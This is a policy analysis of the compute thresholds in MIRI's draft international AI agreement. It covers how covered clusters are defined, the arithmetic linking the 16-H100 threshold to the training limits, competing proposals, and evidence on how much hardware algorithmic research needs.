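Suppose three research groups at a university each own one eight-chip H100 server and keep them in the same building. Each group has half the permitted amount, but together they have 24 H100s, which matches MIRI's example of a covered cluster. The definition doesn't mention ownership, so it doesn't matter that the groups have separate budgets and never share their machines.

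Ignoring ownership prevents a company from dividing a data centre among subsidiaries to avoid the rule. But it also means an owner can't tell from its own inventory whether the rule applies. In a university building, someone, presumably the university, would have to keep a list of all the chips. If gaming cards count, a building where two groups had 16 H100s between them would contain a covered cluster once a student brought in a gaming PC, because the total would rise to about 16.4 H100-equivalents.

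The draft forbids splitting up a cluster to take it below the threshold, so moving one of the three servers to another building might not help. The servers would also still count together under the bandwidth test if the campus network connects the buildings at 100 Gbit/s. On a well-connected campus, all of the university's AI chips could count as a single cluster.

#### Gaming PCs and desktops with shared memory

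Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090, its fastest gaming card of 2025, at 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity. Halving this to remove sparsity and multiplying by four bits gives a TPP of 6,704, or about 0.42 of an H100. A room of 38 PCs with one card each would exceed the speed limit. An ordinary household would have far fewer, but a large gaming café or an animation studio could have that many. Each card has 32 GB of memory, so it would take 41 PCs to exceed the memory limit.

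Desktops with shared memory reach the memory limit before the speed limit. Nvidia's DGX Spark is a small desktop computer for AI developers, with 128 GB of memory and roughly an eighth of an H100's speed. Eleven exceed the memory limit, but it would take 127 to exceed the speed limit. In 2025 Apple sold a version of its Mac Studio with 512 GB, so three of those would exceed the memory limit if all of their memory counts. Each cost roughly $10,000, so a small design firm could own a covered cluster worth about $30,000, although MIRI describes its threshold as a set of chips worth about $500,000.

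This result conflicts with MIRI's aim of sparing hobbyists and consumers. Restricting the limit to high-bandwidth memory would exempt both kinds of desktop. But it would also tie the rule to one memory technology, and manufacturers might later build powerful AI chips with another. The rule could instead count memory only on chips above a minimum speed, which would exempt slow desktops whatever type of memory they use.

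### What counts as an AI chip

Most of the doubtful cases depend on the meaning of "AI chip", which the draft leaves to an unwritten annex. The provisional wording in the website's *Article II* describes AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI. It then includes graphics processors in general and NPUs, the small AI processors in many new laptops and phones. Hardware designed for another purpose may also count if people can effectively repurpose it for AI.

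On the broadest reading, the laptops in an ordinary office could count as a covered cluster. Microsoft requires laptops sold under its Copilot+ label to have an NPU that performs at least 40 trillion operations per second. At 8 bits that is a TPP of 320, so about 800 such laptops in one building would exceed the speed limit. Each also has at least 16 GB of memory, which the NPU shares with the rest of the computer. If that memory counts, 81 laptops are enough. A treaty shouldn't rely on officials to ignore offices that its text covers, even though no government would send inspectors to monitor them.

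Scher and colleagues left the term open partly on purpose. They say that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they rely on a cluster's total capacity instead. If an owner could configure the chips to train or run AI and their total capacity exceeds the threshold, the chips need monitoring. A manufacturer can't avoid monitoring by renaming a powerful AI chip. The approach works for a room full of data-centre hardware, where total capacity clearly indicates what the machines could do, but much less well for many weak chips with a large total capacity that nobody could use efficiently.

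The annex matters even more for the parts of the draft that have no size threshold. The article on chip production requires monitoring of all new AI chips until they are installed in declared clusters, and the coalition's technical body would track every sale. If gaming cards count as AI chips, a shop could not simply sell one for a customer to take home. Yet the article on consolidation allows people to keep small numbers of AI chips outside declared facilities. The drafters would have to reconcile the two articles, most easily by exempting chips below a certain speed from production tracking.

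Scher and colleagues suggest distinguishing current AI chips from other chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers in a neural network. An annex based on both features would cover the H100 and exclude most consumer products. It would also exclude gaming cards that, in large numbers, can do useful AI work, so the parties would accept some risk in return for a rule that shops and households could follow.

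### Loose chips

A person with three or four H100s in a workshop does not have a covered cluster, but might gradually collect enough chips to build one. Governments have a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales, which the draft's commentary limits to sales above one H100-equivalent.

The duty for loose chips is weaker than the one for covered clusters. Each government must "ensure" that every covered cluster is in a declared facility, so a single undeclared cluster puts it in breach even if its officials searched hard. With loose chips, a government is in breach only if it fails to make a reasonable attempt, which the draft doesn't define. One government might check every second-hand sale, while another might ask the main distributors for a list once a year and claim to have done enough.

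The commentary doesn't say whether the one-H100 floor applies to each chip or to each purchase. A single RTX 5090 is below the floor, but an order for three is above it, at about 1.3 H100-equivalents. If the floor applies to each chip, someone could buy 38 of these gaming cards without the sale attracting attention, and would have a covered cluster after putting them in one room. If it applies to each purchase, the same buyer could stay below it by ordering two at a time, unless sellers shared their records.

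Registering every chip above one H100-equivalent, which MIRI's draft does not require, would remove most of the doubt about individual data-centre chips because each would have a recorded owner. It would not cover gaming cards, since each card falls below that threshold.

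## Deriving the number from a limit on training

Once drafters have defined a cluster and chosen a limit on training, they can calculate how long a cluster of any size would take to reach that limit. MIRI's figure of 16 H100s is based mainly on this calculation.

### The time a cluster needs

The calculation is a single division:

time = training limit ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

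If the limit is in FLOP and the speed is in FLOP/s, the result is in seconds. Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a real training run achieves.

Scher and colleagues assume that the owner trains with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, which they consider realistic but optimistic. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so 16 of them achieve:

16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

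At that speed, a run of 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) takes about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) takes 731 days, or two years. Training with 16-bit numbers at full speed would take the same time, because the H100 is half as fast at 16 bits.

The table applies the same assumptions to other cluster sizes. It includes 10^23 FLOP, the level above which MIRI's draft bans further training of older models.

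| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 64 | 44 hours | 18 days | 6 months |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

Doubling the number of chips halves the training time. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take about four years with 8 chips, two years and eight months with 12, two years with 16, and 19 months with 20. The arithmetic alone doesn't justify choosing 16, so drafters have to decide how long they want a violator's training run to take. Scher and colleagues describe two years as only somewhat impractical for a violator. With 8 chips, the hardware might be obsolete before the run finished, since AI chips typically have a life cycle of only a few years.

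### How precision and utilisation change the result

The two-year figure depends on how well the violator uses the chips. The next table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach 10^24 FLOP under different assumptions.

| Utilisation | 16-bit training | 8-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 40% | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 2 years |
| 100% | 2 years | 1 year |

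If violators were limited to 16-bit training at 40% utilisation, an agreement could allow 40 H100s and still keep the two-year margin. MIRI's assumptions are therefore fairly cautious, which is sensible because the rule has to work against skilled engineers. No H100 cluster at MIRI's threshold could finish in less than a year, because that would require more than 100% utilisation.

A set of newer chips could be faster without counting as a cluster. Nvidia's B300 can perform at least 12,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second and has 288 GB of memory. An owner could keep four of them undeclared, since a fifth would exceed the memory limit. If an entire training run used 4-bit operations at 50% utilisation, those four chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 months.

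The draft counts FLOP as either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as one full operation, so an owner can't halve the official size of a run by switching from 16 bits to 8. But a 4-bit operation also counts in full, even if it contributes less to the finished model. A cluster that reaches the legal limit sooner by using 4-bit numbers won't necessarily reach a dangerous capability sooner.

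### The limits that 16 chips protect less well

MIRI's draft has three training limits but only one cluster threshold, so the threshold can't protect all three equally. It protects the Monitored Threshold least. Scher and colleagues accept that people could reach 10^22 FLOP on undeclared chips in about a week. An owner of 16 H100s could complete 50 runs of that size in a year without asking for approval. The approval procedure for such runs would depend on the owner's honesty, or on someone else reporting the owner.

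The ban on further training of older models is a more serious problem. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and they have published many of these for anyone to download, so no agreement could get the copies back. The draft therefore allows people to keep using older models but prohibits training one further with more than 10^23 FLOP, so that nobody can modify it substantially.

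Sixteen H100s reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, which is short enough for an ordinary research project. The people involved would have to keep it secret for ten weeks instead of two years. To give this ban a two-year margin as well, the agreement would have to lower the threshold to a single H100, because two would reach the limit in about 19 months. The parties could instead raise the limit on further training to 10^24 FLOP, but that would permit ten times as much modification.

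It is unclear how much a violator could gain in those 73 days. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a model that anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so another 10^23 FLOP would add only 2%. But the violator would start with a capable model and could use all the extra computation to improve it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges many uncertainties about how computation used after the initial training affects performance. If a little further training can make an old model much more dangerous, a threshold of 16 is less safe than the two-year figure suggests.

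### Why MIRI chose 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP

The cluster threshold cannot be better justified than the training limits it is derived from. MIRI limits FLOP instead of capabilities because developers can calculate a run's total FLOP before it begins. It aims to let the world have the most advanced AI possible without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe, but nobody knows how advanced that is.

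Researchers can forecast the results of larger runs using "scaling laws", which Jared Kaplan and colleagues described in 2020. These relate the computation used in training to a model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen. A company can fit a curve to several small runs and extend it to a large one. MIRI gives two reasons why this doesn't identify a safe limit. Prediction error doesn't directly measure what a model can do, so researchers would have to link it to a test of ability, and then show that the test reflects ability in the real world. The curve also assumes that algorithms and data quality stay the same, but both are improving quickly. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if a halt effectively stopped that improvement.

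Without a forecast, MIRI based the ban's threshold on existing models. It set the threshold slightly below the computation used to train models that were close to the frontier in 2025 and that it did not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and R1 with about 4 × 10^24. The threshold is much further below the computation used for the largest models of that time. MIRI recommends this much caution partly because frontier models already seemed close to some dangerous capabilities. AI companies had begun to say that they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons.

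The gap also allows for better algorithms. MIRI expected an agreement to take effect one to two years after it wrote, and cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. On that estimate, a run of 10^24 FLOP on the day the agreement began would match a run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI wrote, and would produce a model roughly as capable as R1 or gpt-oss-120B, or somewhat better. MIRI adds that more recent data suggest a much faster trend, which would use up the allowance sooner.

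The Monitored Threshold has a different purpose. Monitoring training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would show the authorities whether algorithms were still improving despite the ban on research. Inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless, according to Scher and colleagues, and hobbyists are unlikely to train one that large by accident.

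Scher and colleagues' case for the 10^22 FLOP limit is partly circular. They argue that the limit is high enough to spare hobbyists because reaching it takes 16 H100s about a week, and they argue for 16 H100s because that number fits well with the limit. The two figures are consistent, but neither independently supports the other. The ban at 10^24 FLOP has a firmer basis because it comes from the record of real models.

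MIRI describes its choice as a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms and data that exist before the agreement, and that 10^22 FLOP would be too little even with algorithms developed illegally afterwards. But the lower figure applies only where owners report their larger runs. The owner of an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could use 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year without anyone checking the methods. The parties would in practice be betting that illegal algorithms are not dangerous even at 50 times the 10^22 FLOP figure.

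In an online discussion of these limits, one commenter argued that enforcement should be given more weight. If 10^20 FLOP were enough to train a superintelligence, which the commenter thought possible, a single H100 could train it in little more than a day. The commenter believed no authority could prevent that, and wanted a plan that didn't depend on doing so. MIRI accepts that ease of monitoring favours higher limits, but chose not to give this much weight. It also concedes that inspectors probably can't monitor clusters of 16 H100s reliably, though they might detect a run of an unprecedented 730 days.

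Someone with a different aim could reasonably choose other limits. MIRI notes that a person worried about job losses might want to prevent any model from surpassing existing ones, since even small improvements could put people out of work. MIRI is mainly concerned with superintelligence and would accept somewhat better models if it knew they were safe. Because it doesn't know that, it keeps the limit below the frontier.

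### MIRI's other reasons for 16

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for the cluster threshold besides its fit with the training limits. If these reasons also supported a threshold of 16, that number would be better justified than it is by the time calculation alone.

Scher and colleagues argue that small-scale training, of the kind 16 H100s could do in a realistic time, probably poses minimal risk. This argument depends on the time calculation, because the amount of training is the cluster's speed multiplied by the time available. It also depends on the judgement that runs below 10^24 FLOP are safe, which it does nothing further to support. They add that the threshold is sufficient only in combination with a ban on research into better algorithms, so the argument would fail if the ban were ineffective.

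A threshold of 16 H100s would affect few hobbyists and consumers, because very few individuals own more than that. This is true regardless of the calculation, but it only shows that the threshold shouldn't be extremely low. A threshold of 64 or 1,000 would affect even fewer people. The small effect on hobbyists also doesn't clearly favour 16 over eight, since eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, which is also far beyond a normal hobby budget.

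The difficulty of finding small clusters is also independent of the training limit. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because lower thresholds would be increasingly infeasible to enforce. They are unsure how easily inspectors could find data centres with 1,000 chips, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. On this ground alone, a drafter would choose a threshold in the hundreds or thousands. The difficulty of detection therefore helps explain why Scher and colleagues did not go below 16, but not why they went that low.

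The only other argument Scher and colleagues give for a low threshold is that it makes a training run harder to split among sites. A violator who wanted to reach 10^24 FLOP in 30 days would need about 390 H100s, or 25 undeclared sites of 16 chips each. With a threshold of 64, seven sites would be enough, though slow connections between them would increase both counts. This argument adds the number of sites a violator has to conceal to the single-cluster calculation, but the number of chips required still comes from the training limit.

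The training limit is a reason to set the threshold low, but the interests of ordinary owners and the difficulty of enforcement are reasons to raise it. If negotiators raised the training limit tenfold, they could raise the cluster threshold to 160 and keep the two-year margin. This would benefit both owners and inspectors, and the argument about multiple sites would be the only reason left for a lower threshold.

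### The argument for 64 chips

A commenter in another online discussion of MIRI's draft thought that a threshold of 16 H100s was a bit too low and suggested about 64. The commenter argued that the agreement should allow anything less powerful than the largest training runs at the time, because those runs had not caused a catastrophe. They used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to an estimate the commenter took from the research organisation Epoch AI. Assuming 16-bit training at 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to match that.

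The commenter then assumed that an undeclared cluster should need about 50 years to train a frontier model, and that better algorithms would cut the computation required tenfold, to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Performing that much computation in 50 years takes about 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is the output of about 64 H100s.

One of MIRI's drafters replied that they disagreed about the cluster size largely because of the difference between 10^24 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The drafter also recommended assuming 8-bit training, which developers had begun to use. That change alone reduces the commenter's result from 64 chips to 32.

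The reply is right that the training limit matters, but the two sides also disagreed about time. The table shows the largest cluster that fits each combination of their assumptions, for 8-bit training at 50% utilisation.

| Training to prevent (FLOP) | If it must take 2 years | If it must take 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 16 H100s | Fewer than 1 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 800 H100s | 32 H100s |

The commenter would allow 50 times as much training as MIRI but wanted reaching that limit to take 25 times as long. These differences almost cancel out, so the two proposals look similar. Combining the commenter's training limit with MIRI's two-year margin would give a threshold of 800 H100s, while combining MIRI's limit with the commenter's 50-year margin would require every H100 to be declared.

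The tenfold allowance for better algorithms is the weakest part of the commenter's case. Another participant pointed out that algorithms had already improved more than tenfold over the previous 50 years. A tenfold improvement takes about two years at the threefold annual rate that MIRI cites. The commenter's figure would be cautious only if the ban on research worked very well for decades.

The discussion also raised memory as a constraint. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory in total, and a standard training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with more than about 80 billion parameters would not fit. An owner could move some of the data to slower storage, but training would take longer. The memory limit makes an undeclared cluster less dangerous than its speed alone suggests, particularly for copying the largest models. It offers less protection at 10^24 FLOP, where a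 developer can train a smaller model on more text.

### The same calculation for other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in several proposals, including the hardware limits in the April 2025 edition of *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues. The plan would require a licence for hardware above 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) and prohibit hardware above 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s). It would also require a licence for training above 10^25 FLOP and ban training above 10^27 FLOP.

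The table shows how long a cluster just below each proposal's lower hardware threshold would take to reach that proposal's training limits. As before, the calculation measures the threshold at 16 bits and assumes the owner trains at 8 bits with 50% utilisation.

| Proposal | Largest unregulated cluster | Time to training that needs approval, a licence or registration | Time to banned training |
|---|---|---|---|
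| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| Aguirre | About 1,000 H100s | 116 days | 32 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | About 100 H100s | 3.2 years | About 320 years |

MIRI's draft has the lowest hardware threshold but allows the least time in both columns, because its training limits are lower still. *A Narrow Path* allows the most time. Under that plan, an owner with 100 unlicensed H100s would need more than three years to reach even the lower limit, at which training requires a licence, so the hardware rule protects that limit too. To protect its Monitored Threshold equally well, MIRI's draft would have to prohibit undeclared clusters with as little as a tenth of an H100's power, which would include many gaming PCs.

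Koopmanschap and Barten also list a 2025 proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues that would ban training above 10^25 FLOP but sets no hardware threshold. With MIRI's two-year margin, the formula would give a threshold of 160 H100s.

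## How low the threshold must go to catch AI research

MIRI's figure of 16 chips is based mainly on how long an undeclared cluster would take to train a large model. AI research is harder to catch, because finding a better training method can take far less hardware than training a leading model. Researchers can try a new method on a small model and compare the result with a similar model trained without it. If the method works, anyone who adopts it needs less computation to reach the same capability. A training limit of 10^24 FLOP then permits a more capable model than the drafters intended, and the cluster threshold derived from that limit provides less protection.

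Inspectors could check experiments that need a cluster large enough to meet the declaration threshold, but researchers who need fewer chips can work unobserved.

### The hardware behind 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much hardware researchers had used to develop methods that leading models later adopted. Peter Barnett works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft agreement. He chose Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because they were the best open models at release and their developers had described the training in detail, and he also examined the earlier models that each built on. He found 36 innovations in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. A method counted only if the developers had used or adapted it, so the list leaves out much-cited ideas that never reached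 these models.

For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to add up the FLOP for every model the researchers trained, including comparison runs that left out part of the method to see whether it mattered. He also added up the speed of the chips they used. His table has a FLOP estimate for all 36 innovations but a hardware figure for only 23, because many papers don't describe their hardware.

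Nine of the 36 took negligible computation. Eight of those nine are more efficient ways to compute the same result. Researchers can confirm such a gain with a few training steps instead of training a whole model, though those steps may need many chips.

Barnett's main finding is that about half of the innovations would still have been possible even if hardware had been capped at eight H100s, or total FLOP at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. He concludes that limits on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

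The table gives some examples, with hardware converted to H100s at 16 bits.

| Innovation | Year | Purpose | Experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | The basic design of most current language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| AdamW | 2017 | A rule for adjusting a model's parameters at each step | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.33 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | A faster way to compute how words in a text relate | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
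| FP8-LM | 2023 | Training with 8-bit numbers | 1.1 × 10^23 | 16 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | Dividing the memory that training needs among many chips | Negligible | 51 |
| PTD-P | 2021 | Combining several ways to split one training run among chips | Negligible | 485 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Training a model to predict several words at once | 3.9 × 10^23 | Not given |

Of the 23 innovations with a hardware figure, 13 needed no more than eight H100s, 15 no more than 16, and 20 no more than 100. The largest, PTD-P, used fewer than 500. Half of the 36 innovations took less than 10^21 FLOP of total computation, 24 took less than 10^22, and 29 took less than 10^23.

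None of the 36 papers reached 10^24 FLOP, even counting all of a paper's experiments together. MIRI's ban on large training runs would therefore not have stopped any of this work. Twelve papers used more than 10^22 FLOP in total, so at most 12 could have included a run large enough to need approval.

A threshold of 16 would have caught the eight of the 23 innovations that used more than 16 H100s. Seven of those are methods for dividing training among many chips, which are of little use to someone who has only a small cluster. The eighth, ZeRO-Offload, moves data into a computer's ordinary memory so that fewer chips can train a large model. The threshold would have missed the Transformer, AdamW and FlashAttention, which help a small cluster as much as a large one.

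### The Transformer

The Transformer shows how little hardware an important discovery can take. Researchers at Google published the design in June 2017, in a paper about machine translation. They trained all their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. By Barnett's figures, that machine was less than a tenth as fast as a single H100, and all the experiments in the paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Sixteen H100s at 50% utilisation, training with 8-bit numbers, could do that much in about 42 minutes.

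Yet the Transformer cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress, according to an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that Scher and colleagues cite. A rule requiring owners to declare clusters of 16, eight or even two H100s would not have caught the Transformer experiments.

The example is less clear-cut than it looks from these numbers. Google had much more hardware than this one machine, and the paper doesn't count abandoned attempts. The design also built on several years of other people's research. The translation results didn't show how well much larger Transformers would work. Other researchers learned this by training GPT-2, GPT-3 and their successors, at far greater expense.

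### What 16 chips can do in a month

Sixteen H100s can perform about 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP in 30 days, again assuming 8-bit training and 50% utilisation. OpenAI never published how much computation it used to train GPT-2, but it was probably between 10^21 and 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could therefore train between 20 and 40 models of GPT-2's size every month, which would let a researcher test a dozen variations of a method and repeat the promising ones.

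In the same month, the owner could do enough computation to repeat the experiments behind any one of 25 of Barnett's 36 innovations. The other 11 would take longer, up to a little over nine months for multi-token prediction. A team limited to 16 chips could have done the computation for all 36 in about three years. Some innovations would still have been out of reach, because they need many chips at once or models too large for the cluster's memory.

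This calculation fills a gap in the hardware figures. Of the twelve innovations that took more than 10^22 FLOP, ten have no hardware figure. Barnett found that research using more computation usually runs on larger clusters, so the share that fitted within 16 H100s, 15 out of 23, is probably too high for the catalogue as a whole.

### How far the catalogue can be trusted

Barnett acknowledges limits to his method, some of which make research appear to need less computing power than it does. His catalogue contains only published successes, so it leaves out failed experiments and early trials. It counts the paper that introduced each method but not the later work that confirmed it in larger models. It also excludes research that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept secret, which is often done at the largest scale.

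Only a very large number of failed projects would change the conclusion. An innovation in the middle of the catalogue took about 10^21 FLOP. If ten failed projects of the same size came before it, the total would be 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s eight days. With a hundred failures, it would take them about 74 days.

Other limitations of the catalogue make research appear to need more computation than it does. The researchers in it had plenty of hardware and little reason to use less. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, or run the same chips for longer. Barnett expects that they would also look for different things, and that a strict cap might steer them towards methods that take little computation to develop and suit models that take little computation to train. Those are the methods that would most undermine an agreement like MIRI's.

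The catalogue also covers only pretraining. Much recent progress has come from post-training, in which developers take a model that can already predict text and train it to follow instructions or reason through problems. Post-training has generally used much less computation than pretraining, so experiments on it may fit even more easily on a small cluster. It is also an obvious choice for a group with 16 chips, because the group could start from a capable model that anyone can download. Barnett warns that the difference in computation may not last, because companies are spending more and more on post-training.

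Excluding innovations that took a negligible amount of computation, the FLOP used per innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The speed of the hardware used roughly doubled each year (1.4 to 2.8). A dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much speed each year, so researchers were also spending more money. If these trends lasted until 2028, the median innovation would involve about 1,000 H100s, and a threshold far above 16 H100s would catch half of the new methods.

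However, the trend describes what researchers chose to use, and Barnett thinks part of the increase came from their having more hardware. It would be risky to conclude that research on 16 chips will stop being productive, because the trend is equally consistent with researchers using all the chips their employers bought.

### The case that research needs large clusters

One argument that small clusters are harmless is that a method has to work in large models to matter, and small tests don't always show whether it will. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of past algorithmic progress came from innovations whose benefit grows with model size. Such an innovation may look like a modest improvement in a small test. It could even make a small model worse and a large one better, and a researcher with 16 chips would then discard it. If most progress is of this kind,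 limits on computation, including legal ones, could slow it substantially.

This is a serious objection to Barnett's conclusion, since his figures mostly describe the initial small tests. The objection is weaker under an agreement that prohibits large models. Someone who found a method with tests of 10^21 FLOP would have to trust it to still work after a 500,000-fold increase in compute to train a model as large as the biggest in existence, but only a thousandfold increase to train one at MIRI's limit of 10^24. Methods that help only in very large models would also be of little use to a violator with a small cluster, and progress on methods that work well in small models appears to be slower.

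AI companies' use of computation also suggests that research takes a lot of hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You that only 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its models. The other 90% went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Other researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. Companies would be unlikely to use this much computation on research if a few servers were enough.

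But a company racing competitors has reasons to spend heavily that a secret project would not have. A method that saves 1% of the cost of a very expensive training run can pay for a large experiment, and finishing a month earlier may be worth more than the chips. Drafters need to know how much progress these companies would still make with a thousandth of the hardware, and they can't infer that from the spending, which shows only that extra experiments are valuable to the companies.

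### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure directly how much AI research depends on chips. They wanted to know whether AI systems doing AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips, but the measurement also bears on how well people could do research under a cap.

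They estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computation and research staff, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, a laboratory short of chips can make up much of the loss with more people, who choose and design experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, computation and staff each become less useful without the other. If σ is zero, extra staff can't compensate for missing chips at all.

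An employer that wants to keep costs down will use more of whichever input becomes relatively cheaper, and the size of that shift reveals σ:

ln(research computation ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computation) + constant

Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. This pattern gave a σ of 2.58, which means that staff and computation can easily replace each other.

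They then tried assuming that research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. Those models had grown so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A cluster threshold would restrain research only weakly if σ is 2.58, but very strongly if σ is zero. Suppose that staff and computation initially count equally, and that an agreement removes 99% of a laboratory's computation but none of its staff. The laboratory would keep about 35% of its effective research effort if σ is 2.58, and 1% if σ is zero.

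The data can't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much computation for research as for training in every year. Josh You's estimate for the same company and year implies nine times as much for research as for training, though the two may define research differently. If the ratio stayed constant, its level wouldn't affect the result. If it changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu say that the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

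Later work has not resolved the question. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could randomly vary the staff and computation they give research teams and compare the results. A cheaper option they suggest is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the computation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that a shortage of computation for experiments could hold back AI research, but leaves this out of its model.

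Even if the pessimistic estimate is correct, it is less reassuring for a drafter than it seems, because computation might well limit research at today's frontier without doing much to limit research aimed at models of 10^24 FLOP. The model behind the estimate divides research computation by the size of a leading model. An agreement that capped training at 10^24 FLOP would shrink the leading models too, so experiments close to their size would take less computation. Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, enough for 500 experiments at a thousandth of the permitted maximum, each roughly the size of GPT-2.

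### AI agents as researchers

If AI agents can do research, a small group needs fewer skilled people. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues summarise tests that Anthropic and OpenAI published for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The models generally did better than people who had 8 to 40 hours to make code or training run more efficiently, but they solved few of the complex debugging problems. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported about four times for its own staff. The productivity figures are people's own estimates, and the test problems differ from those that come up in training a real model.

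Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when researchers make an existing model run faster, and least where it takes many, as with a new architecture. Checks that take few resources usually need few chips, so agents may speed up the research that a small cluster can support. But some of these gains are tightly limited. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's speed can at most become twice as fast.

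They also ask whether AI could make progress accelerate without more staff or chips, which is roughly the situation under an agreement. In their model, this would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate is that each point has added 9% since coding agents arrived. They stress that this estimate is very uncertain and that the effect seems to be growing.

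Agents also need chips to run on. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. The owner of 16 H100s would have to divide them between agents and experiments. One copy of DeepSeek-V3, for example, would fill more than half of the cluster's memory, because its 671 billion parameters take up 671 GB at 8 bits each. The owner could instead rent agents that run in a declared data centre, if nobody there noticed what the agents were working on.

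### What each threshold would catch

The table applies Barnett's figures to five possible thresholds. The third column gives the number of innovations whose experiments a cluster of that size could complete in 30 days, based on total FLOP alone.

| Threshold (H100s) | Innovations that used no more hardware (of 23) | Experiments that fit in a month (of 36) | Research the threshold would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
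| 8 | 13 | 25 | Most work on dividing training among chips, and some tests of low-precision training |
| 16 | 15 | 25 | Work on dividing training among dozens of chips or more |
| 100 | 20 | 35 | Work that needs several hundred chips at once |
| 1,000 | 23 | 36 | Nothing in the catalogue, but repeated tests on models near the frontier |
| 10,000 | 23 | 36 | Only the experiments of the largest developers |

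With a threshold of 1,000 chips, an undeclared cluster could test a method in a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 in about five weeks. With a threshold of 10,000, it could run two such tests a week. Thresholds that high would cover almost no research except the programmes of a few companies, which governments already know about.

Lowering the threshold from 100 H100s to 16 would catch five more of the 23 innovations. It would also slow down the compute-intensive research it didn't catch. For ten innovations, the experiments would take a month or less on 100 H100s but between seven weeks and four months on 16. Lowering the threshold to eight would catch only two more innovations and double those times.

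No threshold would catch all AI research. Six of the 23 innovations, including the Transformer and AdamW, used less hardware than a single H100. To catch such work, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong to try.

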